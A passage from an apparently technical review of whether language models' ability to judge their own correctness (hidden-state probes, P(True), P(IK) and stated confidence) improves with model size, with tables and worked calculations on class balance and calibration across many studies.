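| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.83 / 0.58 | 0.71 / 0.59 | 0.88 / 0.69 | 0.77 / 0.67 | 0.84 / 0.91 | 0.50 / 0.60 |

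The probe beat verbalised confidence in 33 of the 36 comparisons. Two of the three exceptions are the maths sets on the 70B model.

The evidence for an effect of size is weak. The 70B model has the highest probe AUROC averaged over the four knowledge sets, at 0.80, but Mistral 7B ties with the 32B model at 0.77. From the 8B to the 70B Llama, AUROC rose by 0.15 on cities, 0.09 on medals and 0.02 on trivia, and fell by 0.01 on birth years. Size may not be the only cause of these changes, because the 8B Llama also appears to be a base model, while the 70B is instruction-tuned. This difference may also explain why verbalised confidence carried no information about the 8B model's knowledge, since base models are often poor at following requests to state their confidence.

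Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues report two other signs that the signal is clearer in larger models. Probes on larger models needed fewer training examples, which Wu and Wei also found for truth probes. The 70B model also had the most dataset pairs where a probe trained on one dataset worked well on the other, though it was the only model that large in the study.

To check whether the probes had only learned which questions look hard, the researchers trained classifiers on text embeddings of the questions, which are numerical summaries that a separate model computes from the wording. This is a stronger surface baseline than the weighted word counts that Ghosh and colleagues use. On trivia, the best embedding classifier reached an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.90, beating the probe on every model. On other topics, the probes did better. For cities, they scored between 0.73 and 0.88, while the embedding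 classifiers scored at most 0.71. The probes' high scores on trivia are therefore weak evidence of self-knowledge, and their transfer to new topics is the better evidence that they read something about the model.

The probe scores may reflect how familiar the subject is to the model. Among Mistral 7B's right answers, the highest scores went to questions about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. A question about A. A. Milne also scored very high, although the model's answer was ten years off. Some models replied "I don't know" to certain questions even though the prompt asked for an answer, and those questions had especially low scores.

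Familiarity would be of little use for predicting the result of a long calculation, which may be why the probe transferred poorly to the word problems. When Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained classifiers on the word problems themselves, accuracy was 0.65 to 0.67 on all six models. The signal for this task is weak and about as strong at 7B as at 70B.

The choice of layer also hurt the 70B probe on maths. Layer 76 of 80 had been chosen using the trivia questions. At layer 32, AUROC was 0.98 on simple arithmetic and 0.63 on word problems, both higher than the AUROC of verbalised confidence. This comparison favours the probe, because layer 32 was chosen using the test results. But it suggests that the 70B model's hidden states contain more information about whether its arithmetic is right than the trivia-trained probe extracted.

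### A rising gain with a flat AUROC

The Pythia models are better suited to a comparison across sizes because they share the same training data. *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych, 2025) tested four of them and two of Google's Gemma 2 models on facts about footballers, films, cities and songs, with prompts such as "The director of the movie Inception is". A linear probe read the hidden state at the end of the prompt and predicted whether the model could recall the answer.

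The labels are based on where the model ranks each token of the right answer among all possible tokens, not on answers it generates. A fact counts as known if more of its tokens rank in the top 500 than in the bottom 30% of the vocabulary, and as forgotten if the opposite holds. This definition of known is generous, because a model that ranks "Christopher" 400th would get credit for it even though it would almost never produce that word. Facts whose tokens all rank between the two limits receive no label, which makes the probe's task easier than separating right answers from wrong ones.

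In the Pythia models, most labelled facts are forgotten, so a classifier that always predicts "forgotten" is already fairly accurate. The probe is therefore measured by how much it improves on this baseline. The last column of the table below is a calculation, explained after the table.

| Pythia model | Baseline accuracy | Probe accuracy | Gain | AUROC | Gain expected if AUROC is always 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
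| 70M | 0.822 | 0.822 | 0.000 | 0.551 | – |
| 1.4B | 0.803 | 0.831 | 0.028 | 0.842 | 0.04 |
| 6.9B | 0.746 | 0.827 | 0.081 | 0.857 | 0.07 |
| 12B | 0.674 | 0.794 | 0.120 | 0.846 | 0.12 |

Probe accuracy falls between 1.4B and 12B. Its gain over the baseline more than quadruples only because the baseline falls faster, as larger models know more of the facts and the two classes become more equal in size. AUROC hardly changes, with the three values differing by at most 0.015 and reported standard deviations of around 0.05. Tamoyan and colleagues nevertheless read the larger gain as a sign that larger models develop more robust representations.

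A simple model of the probe shows that class balance can produce nearly the whole trend. Assume that the scores of known and forgotten facts follow two bell curves of equal width. An AUROC of 0.85 then means that the centres of the curves are d = 1.47 standard deviations apart. If π is the share of forgotten facts, the best possible cut-off lies c = ln(π/(1 − π))/d from the midpoint between the curves, and the gain over the baseline is

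gain = π·Φ(d/2 + c) + (1 − π)·Φ(d/2 − c) − π,

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. For the 12B model, π is 0.674, which gives c = 0.50 and an accuracy of 0.794, so the gain is 0.12. The same calculation gives 0.07 for the 6.9B model and 0.04 for the 1.4B model. These values are close to the measured ones, although the calculation assumes that the probe is equally good on all three models. When forgotten facts dominate, a probe needs very strong evidence before it can profitably predict "known", so it rarely departs from the baseline.

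The effect is reversed in Gemma 2. From the 2B model to the 9B model, AUROC rose from 0.896 to 0.903, but the gain fell from 0.311 to 0.265 because the baseline rose from 0.509 to 0.564. A reader who looked only at the gains would conclude that size helps in Pythia and hurts in Gemma.

Only the 70M model clearly lacks the signal. Its probe never improved on the baseline, and the probe's AUROC was close to chance. Tamoyan and colleagues conclude that a model needs some minimum size for the signal to appear, but that the signal's strength is not proportional to size. The data are consistent with that conclusion but cannot show how sharp the threshold is, because the next model in the study is 20 times as large. The study did not include the 160M, 410M and 1B models from the same family.

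They also probed the 1.4B model during training, at checkpoints 5,000 steps apart. In the untrained model, the probe was no better than the baseline. The probe's accuracy on its training facts then rose quickly and levelled off early, while its accuracy on test facts rose more gradually. But the fully trained model's average gain is only 0.028, so accuracy is a poor measure of when the signal appeared.

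### Other comparisons across sizes

Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025), in *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, concluded that larger models are not consistently better at representing uncertainty. They trained a separate probe for each of 16 question sets, which cover facts, common sense, school science, maths and programming. The probes' best-layer accuracy, averaged over all the sets, rose only from 0.674 for Llama 3.2 1B to 0.680 for Llama 3.2 3B and 0.687 for Llama 3.1 8B.

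These averages are rough. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 0.44 to 0.69 and then fell to 0.58 as the models grew, so the results for individual sets are too noisy to reveal a modest trend. The class-balance problem seen in Pythia can also distort accuracy. The study does not rule out an effect of size, but any effect on these tasks is probably small between 1B and 8B.

Cohen and colleagues found that instruction tuning raised the 8B Llama's average to 0.725, a gain about three times as large as the one from making the model eight times bigger. The evidence from Qwen3 14B is less clear, since its base and instruction-tuned versions both average 0.72.

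They also found that probes trained on different question sets usually point in nearly unrelated directions, so they describe several types of uncertainty. The maths sets were an exception, and probes trained on one of them often worked on the others. If correctness has no single direction, the way its readability changes with model size may depend on the question set.

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, covered a wider range of model sizes, from the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 to a 14B Qwen model. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and gave the models right and wrong answers from the dataset. The labels are therefore the same for every model, so the class balance does not change between models. But these are truth probes by the definition used here, because the models did not write the answers.

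AUROC rose from 0.80 to 0.84 within the GPT-2 family. All eight models with 1B or more parameters scored between 0.91 and 0.97, with no clear relationship to size. Llama 3.2 3B scored highest, and Llama 3.1 8B scored lower than Llama 3.2 1B.

The apparent jump between 774 million and 1 billion parameters may not be due to size alone. The three small models are base models from 2019, while the others are much newer and, according to Cho and colleagues, all instruction-tuned. They say they cannot separate the effect of scale from that of instruction tuning with their data.

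The difference was larger when probes were trained on several question sets and tested on one left out of training. Probes on the GPT-2 models reached an average AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.56, while those on the five newer models tested reached 0.73 to 0.91. Among the newer models, AUROC rose with size in both families with two models, from 0.73 for Llama 1B to 0.80 for Llama 3B and from 0.85 for Qwen2 1.5B to 0.91 for Qwen2 7B. This is some evidence that larger models encode correctness more uniformly across topics, but two sizes per family are too few to establish a trend.

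### Probes on chains of reasoning

Reasoning models write long chains of thought before answering, so a probe has more to work with than the question alone. Zhang and colleagues split these chains at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", where the model often begins a new attempt. Another model extracted the intermediate answer from each part and graded it. The probe read the last-layer hidden state at the end of each part, after the answer had appeared.

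The study covered five models that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning examples from its R1 model, three built on Qwen and two on Llama. It also included QwQ-32B, a separate reasoning model. The search over probe designs included linear probes and small neural networks, and it selected a linear probe in 15 of 24 cases.

The table shows macro F1, which combines how many of the right and wrong answers the probe identifies with how often its predictions are correct. It gives both classes equal weight, so a probe cannot score well by always predicting the more common one.

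| Model | GSM8K | MATH (competition problems) | AIME | KnowLogic (logic puzzles) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Llama 8B | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Llama 70B | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.67 |

Macro F1 rises in 11 of the 12 steps from one model size to the next within a family. Zhang and colleagues also report that AUROC is generally higher on larger models and exceeds 0.9 for the 32B Qwen model on AIME. The consistency across tasks is more convincing than the AIME result, which is fragile because it rests on 104 intermediate answers to 25 problems.

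However, part of the apparent improvement still comes from the models' higher accuracy. On MATH, the probes' Brier score improved from 0.12 to 0.10 to 0.09 as the Qwen models grew. If the test answers were right as often as the training answers, always predicting the average accuracy would also have improved the score, from about 0.22 to 0.16 to 0.13. The probes' error was therefore about 44% lower than this baseline's at 1.5B, 38% lower at 7B and 32% lower at 32B, so by this measure the probes became less useful. On GSM8K, the reduction for the Qwen models grew from 31% to 40% and then stayed there. For the two Llama models, it grew from 17% to 47% on GSM8K and from 21% to 30% on MATH.

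Reasoning training also seems to improve the probe's predictions. On MATH, the probe did much better on the 8B reasoning model than on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has the same size and architecture. The gap remained when Zhang and colleagues tested only the reasoning model's final answers. They suggest that training on long chains of thought strengthens the model's internal signal of correctness, although the two models also wrote different solutions and made different mistakes.

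*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) found that a probe reached the same AUROC, 0.81, on Qwen3 models of 4B and 8B. The probe was a small transformer that read the hidden states from successive steps of the models' reasoning on hard maths problems. A classifier using eleven features of the text, such as how often the model backtracks, came close, with 0.78 at 4B and 0.77 at 8B. Both models attempted the same problems, but each wrote its own solutions. Doubling the size is also too small a step for the result to count against a gradual improvement.

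The study shows that equal AUROCs can conceal differences between probes. Subhnil and colleagues restarted the models many times from different points in their failed solutions to see whether a right answer was still possible. In some failures, one step made recovery nearly impossible. In others, the model could still have succeeded from every point they checked. At 8B, the probe rated 81% of failures with a fatal step as more likely right than wrong, compared with 47% of failures that stayed recoverable. After adjusting for problem difficulty, solution length and other factors, the gap between the two types of failure was 12.5 percentage points at 8B and 3.7 points at 4B, even though the probes had the same AUROC on both models.

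### What the probe adds to output confidence

A correctness probe can do well by detecting the same confidence that appears in the model's output probabilities. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, tried to isolate what a probe detects beyond that confidence. The probe predicts the model's loss on each token of Wikipedia text. This loss is high when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. Carmichael measured the rank correlation between probe score and loss after controlling for the highest output probability and the length of the hidden-state vector. Across 14 models, these controls removed 60% of the original correlation on average.

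The remaining correlation did not grow with model size. In Qwen 2.5, it stayed between 0.21 and 0.28 from 0.5B to 32B. In Llama, it was 0.29 at 1B but only 0.09 at 3B and 8B. In Pythia, it was 0.30 at 70M, 0.11 at 410M, 0.25 at 1B, 0.11 at 1.4B and 0.24 at 12B. More flexible probes recovered little of what was missing from the weak models.

Carmichael attributes the losses in Pythia to architecture, because both weak models have 24 layers and 16 attention heads (the parts of each layer that collect information from earlier tokens). A second version of the 1.4B model, trained on data without duplicates, had the same weakness, but it has the same design as the first, so the evidence still covers only two of the family's eight designs. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B also have the same number of layers, number of heads and hidden-state width as each other, yet the correlation is 0.09 for Llama and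 0.31 for Mistral. Architecture therefore cannot be the whole explanation, and Carmichael thinks training also plays a role. In the 1.4B Pythia model, the correlation fell from 0.31 after 1,000 training steps to 0.11 at the end of training, while the model kept getting better at predicting text.

This result is compatible with that of Tamoyan and colleagues, whose probe worked almost as well on Pythia 1.4B as on Pythia 12B. They did not control for output confidence, so their probe may rely mostly on information that the 1.4B model's output probabilities also contain.

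Loss on Wikipedia text is also a poor substitute for the correctness of an answer. When Carmichael applied the probe to fluent falsehoods from TruthfulQA, its AUROC was 0.50 to 0.57 on three models. The study is good evidence that size does not guarantee an internal signal beyond output confidence, but it does not show that correctness probes fail on the weak models.

### Threshold, steady rise or no trend

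For simple factual recall, the evidence fits a threshold followed by a plateau. The error of correctness probes on Pythia barely fell between 1.4B and 12B, from 0.158 to 0.154. It would have fallen to about 0.10 if the probes had improved at the rate Wu and Wei found for truth probes on Qwen2.5. Changes in which facts each model knows could have masked some improvement, but they are unlikely to have cancelled it almost exactly in both Pythia and Gemma.

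On broader knowledge questions, probes seem to improve only slowly with model size, if at all. Between the 8B and 70B Llama models, probe error on trivia fell from 0.196 to 0.174, but it would have fallen to about 0.12 if it had decreased at the same rate as truth-probe error. The larger improvements on cities and medals could reflect better transfer between topics, but they come from a single pair of models with different post-training.

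Steady improvement with model size is clearest for probes on intermediate answers in chains of reasoning, especially in the Llama models, where the probes improved even after allowing for the larger models' higher accuracy. On maths word problems, when the probe is applied before the model begins its answer, the signal is weak at every size tested and shows no trend with size.

A better test would match the models' right and wrong answers for difficulty and number before scoring the probes. Otherwise, any measured trend mixes changes in the hidden states with changes in the mistakes the models make.

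## Asking models to judge their own answers: P(True) and P(IK)

The expectation that larger models judge their own answers better comes mostly from Kadavath and colleagues. They reported that nearly every measure of self-evaluation improved as models grew from 800 million to 52 billion parameters. Their four models are base models trained on the same data, so this is one of the cleanest comparisons across sizes.

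### Judging answers from an existing test

Kadavath and colleagues began with multiple-choice questions. The prompt labelled each option with a letter, and the probability the model gave each letter served as its confidence in that option. On BIG Bench, a large and varied collection of test tasks, ECE fell as the models grew, and it fell further when the prompt included five solved examples. The largest models were also well calibrated on LogiQA, a set of logic problems that were difficult for them. Across the BIG Bench tasks, accuracy and calibration were not noticeably correlated, which suggests that good calibration does not simply follow from high accuracy.

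Calibration depends on the format. It was worse when the models had to write out an option in full, and much worse when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", which even the 52B model chose too rarely. Ordinary multiple choice only requires a model to compare the options, whereas "none of the above" requires it to decide whether any of them is right.

They then tested that ability directly by showing the models a question with either the right answer or a randomly chosen wrong one, and asking whether the answer was true or false. Both accuracy and calibration improved with size, and the 52B model was well calibrated except at the extremes, where it was overconfident. Like a truth probe, this test uses the same labels for every model, but it measures the model's stated judgment. Truth probes also improve steadily with size.

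A version of the model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback appeared badly miscalibrated. Raising the temperature to 2.5, which means dividing the model's log probabilities by 2.5 and renormalising them, largely fixed this on three tests. With two options, for example, a probability of 0.99 has log-odds of ln(0.99/0.01) = 4.6. Dividing by 2.5 gives 1.84, a probability of 0.86. The training had made the model's probabilities too extreme without destroying the information in them. Kadavath and colleagues warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause damage that a temperature change cannot repair.

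### P(True) on the model's own answers

Next, the models answered questions and judged their own answers. The main tasks were TriviaQA, arithmetic, GSM8K, HumanEval (writing short Python functions) and Lambada (filling in a missing word in a passage). The P(True) prompt shows the sampled answer after "Proposed Answer:", followed by the question "Is the proposed answer:", the two options, and "The proposed answer is:".

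Models find it harder to judge their own answers than answers from a test, because they have already found their own plausible enough to produce. Kadavath and colleagues measured this by having models of each size judge answers from models of every size. Answers from smaller models were always easier to judge, and larger models were better judges. As models grow, they therefore get better at judging, but their own mistakes become harder to detect. The improvement in judging outweighed the added difficulty, since AUROC rose with size even when models judged their own answers.

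Examples in the prompt mainly improved calibration. With six generic examples in a fixed prompt, the 52B model's P(True) separated right answers from wrong ones quite well, but the probabilities were poorly calibrated. Most were close to 0.5, and on arithmetic almost all were above it. Replacing the generic examples with 20 from the task itself brought the probabilities much closer to the actual frequencies of correct answers, but improved AUROC less. One would expect this if the examples mostly show the model how often such answers are right.

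Performance also improved when the prompt listed five of the model's own answers to the question before asking about one of them. The benefit was large for short answers and smaller for code and word problems. The list shows the model whether its answers agree, so this version of P(True) partly measures agreement among samples. Combined with 20 examples, the list gave the best Brier score on every task.

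Agreement among a model's answers is, on its own, a less dependable sign of correctness as models grow. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 200 answers per question and used their entropy, which is higher when the answers vary more, to predict whether the model could solve the problem. On HumanEval, the AUROC of this signal fell with model size because larger models often wrote many different correct programs.

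### Whether verification improves faster than generation

Answers with P(True) above 0.5 were right much more often than the average answer, and this difference grew with model size. Kadavath and colleagues take this as a sign that verification improves faster than generation. However, the difference also depends on how often the model is right in the first place. If a share a of all answers is right, and the judge is R times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one, then

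accuracy of accepted answers = aR / (aR + 1 − a).

The table shows the result for a judge with R = 3, such as one that accepts 75% of right answers and 25% of wrong ones. The last column gives the rise in accuracy as a fraction of the largest possible rise.

| Accuracy of all answers | Accuracy of accepted answers | Rise in points | Share of possible rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 9 | 9% |
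| 20% | 43% | 23 | 29% |
| 40% | 67% | 27 | 44% |
| 60% | 82% | 22 | 55% |
| 80% | 92% | 12 | 62% |

The judge is equally good in every row, but the rise in points triples between the first row and the third. On arithmetic, code and word problems, the smallest models were almost always wrong, so the difference would have grown with size even if self-evaluation had not improved. The increase in AUROC is better evidence that larger models are better judges, but it cannot show that judging improves faster than answering, because accuracy and AUROC have no common unit.

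Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, studied the same question in base models from several newer families. They sampled 128 answers to each question, had the same model score them, and measured how much accuracy rose when they kept only the high-scoring answers. Their "relative gap" is this rise as a share of the largest possible rise, as in the last column above, averaged over questions. One score is the probability of "Correct" rather than "Incorrect", which is P(True) with different wording. Another comes from a verdict the model writes after a short justification. The results below are for Qwen-1.5 on GSM8K.

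| Model size | Accuracy | Relative gap, P(True)-style score | Relative gap, written verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 11% | −2% | 0% |
| 1.8B | 33% | 4% | 4% |
| 4B | 50% | 9% | 8% |
| 7B | 53% | 16% | 14% |
| 14B | 64% | −16% | 8% |
| 32B | 70% | −7% | 15% |
| 72B | 75% | 19% | 22% |

The written verdict follows a fairly steady trend, with one dip at 14B, but the P(True)-style score is erratic. At 14B and 32B, keeping the answers the model rated highest lowered accuracy. These two models look like exceptions, since the gap for this score rose in 13 of the 15 steps between neighbouring sizes across six families. Song and colleagues suggest that, with a suitable scoring method, the relative gap grows in proportion to the logarithm of pretraining compute.

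Part of that growth is automatic, because the share of the possible rise increases with accuracy even when judgement does not improve. The share equals a(R − 1) / (1 + a(R − 1)). For the written verdict, the 1.8B model's results correspond to R = 1.14. With the same R, the 72B model's share would be about 10%, but the measured share is 22%. Higher accuracy therefore explains roughly a third of the increase, and better judgement explains the rest. This estimate is rough because it treats all questions as equally hard.

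On trivia, verification did not help at any size. The accuracy of the Qwen-2 models on Natural Questions rose from 7% at 0.5B to 41% at 72B, but filtering by the P(True)-style score never changed it by as much as one percentage point. This is compatible with the finding that P(True) separates right from wrong answers on TriviaQA, because the two studies measure different things. The relative gap depends on comparisons between answers to the same question, while AUROC mostly compares answers to different questions. If P(True) were high for every answer to a familiar question and low for every answer to an unfamiliar one, its AUROC could be high, but it would not help choose between answers to the same question. On trivia, P(True) may therefore measure much the same thing as P(IK), which is whether the model can answer the question.

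Models can be better at verifying factual answers that someone else supplies than at producing the answers themselves. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained models from four families, at two sizes each, on statements of invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease. The models learned to accept the right answer and reject a wrong one before they could produce the right answer. When training moved on to unrelated facts, they lost the ability to produce the answers before the ability to verify them, and the larger models retained more of their ability to verify. For most models, production caught up with verification after enough training. The gap between the two therefore depends on how well the training data covers a fact, as well as on model size.

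The same experiments show a limit to true-or-false judgements. When Davidson and colleagues changed the answer to a factual question and trained the models on the change, the models gave the new answer but still confirmed the old one.

A model of a given size can also get better at answering without getting better at judging its answers. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that training a model to generate better solutions did not by itself improve its verification of them, even on the same task, though training it only to verify did improve its solutions. In Song and colleagues' study, the relative gap showed no consistent trend with size in the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen-1.5 and Qwen-2.5.

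### P(True) in newer models

Phalod (2026) measured the AUROC of P(True) for two instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*. The AUROC rose from 0.77 at 1.5B to 0.89 at 7B on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions. On TruthfulQA, it rose from 0.55 to 0.67 with one prompt wording and from 0.62 to 0.67 with another. The wording made little difference to the 7B model, so part of the improvement with size was greater robustness to the prompt.

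This improvement is comparable to that of truth probes. According to the scaling law that Wu and Wei fitted to Qwen2.5 base models, truth-probe error should fall by about 30% between these two sizes. Measured the same way, as 1 minus AUROC, the error of P(True) fell by about half on ARC-Challenge and by 26% or 12% on TruthfulQA, depending on the prompt. The comparison is rough because the questions differ and there are only two sizes.

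Phalod's method may also make self-evaluation look easier than it is. It counted the option with the highest average log probability per token as the model's answer, instead of having the model write one. A wrong option may have the highest average because of its wording, and the model may still judge it wrong when asked. Such mistakes are probably easier to detect than those the model would make when answering freely, and a larger model would detect more of them.

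Model size did not reliably predict AUROC across families. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, slightly larger than the 7B Qwen model, had an AUROC of 0.46 on ARC-Challenge and 0.49 on TruthfulQA with the default prompt. However, it answered only 28% of the ARC-Challenge questions correctly, close to guessing among four options. The model was trained to reason at length before answering, which the test did not allow. Its low AUROC may therefore reflect an unsuitable test more than poor self-evaluation.

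In *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*, Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026) had five models write their own answers, and a separate grading step compared each answer with a reference. The table gives accuracy and the AUROC of P(True) on TruthfulQA, MMLU (academic subjects) and MedMCQA (medical entrance exam questions).

| Model | TruthfulQA | MMLU | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
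| Ministral 3 3B | 36% / 0.57 | 35% / 0.67 | 20% / 0.65 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 48% / 0.71 | 38% / 0.67 | 19% / 0.67 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 61% / 0.73 | 48% / 0.66 | 31% / 0.67 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 60% / 0.51 | 60% / 0.51 | 40% / 0.50 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65% / 0.71 | 56% / 0.62 | 42% / 0.64 |

Accuracy generally rises with model size, but AUROC does not. On MMLU and MedMCQA, the 3B model's P(True) separates right from wrong answers slightly better than GPT-4.1's. Kapikiran and colleagues also tested other scores, some of which compare several sampled answers. They conclude that self-evaluation quality is largely stable across model sizes.

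The 120B model's P(True) was at chance on all three sets, more likely because of a problem with the prompt than because the model lacked information. The average log probability of its answers reached an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.74. The prompt also asked whether an answer was "factual, informative, unbiased, and safe", so a model could reject a correct answer for being uninformative.

Even without the 120B model, the table shows no clear rise with size. But each model comes from a different family, so differences in training could hide a trend. Kadavath and colleagues found that larger models' mistakes are harder to detect, and Song and colleagues confirmed this in Llama-2 and Qwen-2. AUROC could therefore stay flat even if larger models are better at judging answers. But a user deciding which answers to trust needs a high AUROC on the model's own answers, and in these models it did not improve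 with size.

### Training a model to predict its success

P(IK) avoids the problem of judging a particular answer, since it depends only on the question. Kadavath and colleagues first considered having the model write a percentage, but early experiments showed no major benefit from this approach, so they trained an output head instead. If 20 of the 30 sampled answers to a question are right, the training loss for an estimate p is

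−20 ln p − 10 ln(1 − p),

which is lowest at p = 2/3. The head therefore learns to predict the share of answers that will be right. A high share does not always mean knowledge. For example, a model asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 would be right about three times in four if it picked numbers at random.

On new TriviaQA questions, the larger models' P(IK) was very well calibrated, while the smallest models had higher calibration error. The researchers then tested whether a head trained only on trivia worked on other tasks. The table gives the 52B model's results alongside those for a head trained on trivia, arithmetic, Lambada and Python functions together. Neither head's training included GSM8K problems.

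| Test | AUROC, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on trivia | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| Lambada | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

When the head was trained only on trivia, its AUROC on arithmetic, Lambada and Python functions generally rose with model size. This test is the study's closest counterpart to testing a correctness probe on new topics, and the trend is clearer than in most of the probe studies. One possible reason is that P(IK) training adjusts the whole model, so a larger model can learn a better predictor even if its original hidden states are no easier to read than a smaller model's.

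The high AUROC on arithmetic is less impressive than it looks. The problems range from adding single digits to calculations such as 622 × 363 − 596, so a classifier that only counted digits would probably do well too.

Calibration transferred much less well than ranking, so P(IK) is more reliable for ranking unfamiliar questions than for estimating the chance of a right answer. On Lambada, the trivia-trained head gave low scores to nearly every question, although the model could answer many of them. Its Brier score was 0.431, far worse than the 0.25 it would get by always predicting 0.5. It was also underconfident on most other tasks. Training on four tasks improved calibration on GSM8K, but the head then became overconfident.

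### Self-knowledge or general difficulty

P(IK) could do well on all these tests by tracking how hard questions are in general, so Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12B models. Model A trained on four repetitions of a high-quality dataset, and model B trained on one copy of it mixed with lower-quality web text. The models were about equally capable, but A alone answered 650 TriviaQA questions correctly, and B alone answered another 826 correctly.

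| Model that answered correctly | Mean P(IK) from model A | Mean P(IK) from model B |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0.463 | 0.409 |
| B alone | 0.408 | 0.477 |

Each model gave higher scores to the questions it could answer itself, and the general difficulty of the questions cannot explain this. But the differences are small, at 0.055 for A and 0.068 for B, so P(IK) appears to capture only a modest amount of model-specific knowledge.

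In a second experiment, Kadavath and colleagues measured whether models have an advantage in predicting their own success. They trained models A and B to each predict its own results and, separately, the other's. Both predicted A's results equally well, with an AUROC of 0.863, but B predicted its own results better than A did (0.872 versus 0.846).

B may have been the better predictor overall. Averaging over both sets of results cancels any such difference and leaves the models with an advantage of 0.013 when predicting their own correctness, which is small compared with the 0.36 by which these predictors beat chance. Another model can therefore learn most of what P(IK) learns from examples of which questions the first model gets right. Both models have 12 billion parameters, so the experiment doesn't test whether self-knowledge grows with size.

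Testing that would mean repeating the experiment at several model sizes. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) uses a convenient prompt format for this. Each prompt contains a model's name, a question and a request to predict whether that model will respond correctly, so any model can be trained to predict any other's correctness.

P(IK) also changes with the information in the prompt. For the 52B model, it was 18% on a question about which state established a rodeo hall of fame in 2013, and rose to 78% when the researchers added a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame. On GSM8K, longer correct hints generally raised P(IK) and irrelevant ones lowered it, while hints with faulty reasoning partly misled the model. The head was not trained on articles or hints, so it had learned more than which topics are easy. Still, an article that contains the answer makes the question easier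 for any model, so these results do not separate self-knowledge from general difficulty.

Newer studies that ask models to predict their own performance, without training a head to do so, find little benefit from size. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that most models predicted their success on tasks better than chance, but all were overconfident. Newer and larger models were generally no better at distinguishing tasks they would complete from tasks they would fail, although Anthropic's Claude models did improve. Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025), in *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, tested whether models could predict properties of their own responses, including whether a question would be difficult for them. The models generally did poorly, and larger or more capable models did not consistently do better.

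These results do not contradict the trend for P(IK), because a trained head can extract information that a model does not use when asked directly. The improvement of P(IK) with size is therefore weak evidence that untrained self-predictions will improve too.

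## Confidence stated in words, by model size and in frontier models

P(True) requires a model's output probabilities, and P(IK) requires extra training. Most chatbot users can use neither method, so they can only ask the model to state its confidence. Among small models, this stated confidence hardly depends on model size.

### Nearly constant confidence in small models

Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, tested eleven instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. Each model answered questions from ARC-Challenge and a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA and gave a whole-number confidence score. Median confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model on both question sets. In every family, accuracy rose with size, and expected calibration error (ECE)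 mostly fell. Shen concludes that calibration improves because accuracy rises towards a fixed level of confidence, not because larger models are more cautious.

If two Gemma 3 models, for example, had written 95% after every answer, each model's ECE would have been the absolute difference between 0.95 and its accuracy. The table compares these calculated ECEs with the models' results on ARC-Challenge.

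| | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 25.5% | 89.2% |
| Measured ECE | 0.687 | 0.068 |
| ECE if confidence were always 95% | 0.695 | 0.058 |
| Measured AUROC | 0.516 | 0.509 |
| AUROC if confidence were always 95% | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Stating the same confidence for every question would reproduce both models' expected calibration errors (ECEs) to within 0.01. Judged by ECE, the larger model looks ten times better calibrated, but its stated confidence is no more useful for finding its mistakes.

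Discrimination did improve with size in Qwen2.5, where AUROC rose at every step from 1.5B upwards on both sets.

| Qwen2.5 model | ARC-Challenge: accuracy / ECE / AUROC | TruthfulQA: accuracy / ECE / AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 33.7% / 0.497 / 0.522 | 22.4% / 0.631 / 0.477 |
| 1.5B | 66.5% / 0.210 / 0.492 | 42.9% / 0.412 / 0.495 |
| 3B | 75.0% / 0.229 / 0.554 | 59.0% / 0.389 / 0.537 |
| 7B | 87.9% / 0.043 / 0.579 | 69.2% / 0.211 / 0.581 |
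| 14B | 91.8% / 0.023 / 0.655 | 78.5% / 0.129 / 0.629 |

Between the smallest and largest of these models, 1 minus AUROC fell by 28% on ARC-Challenge and 29% on TruthfulQA. The law that Wu and Wei fitted to truth probes on Qwen2.5 base models predicts a fall of 53% over the same range. This is only a rough sign that stated confidence improves more slowly with model size than truth probes do, because the questions and labels differ and larger models' mistakes are harder to detect. In the Llama models, AUROC on ARC-Challenge rose only from 0.531 at 1B to 0.538 at 8B.

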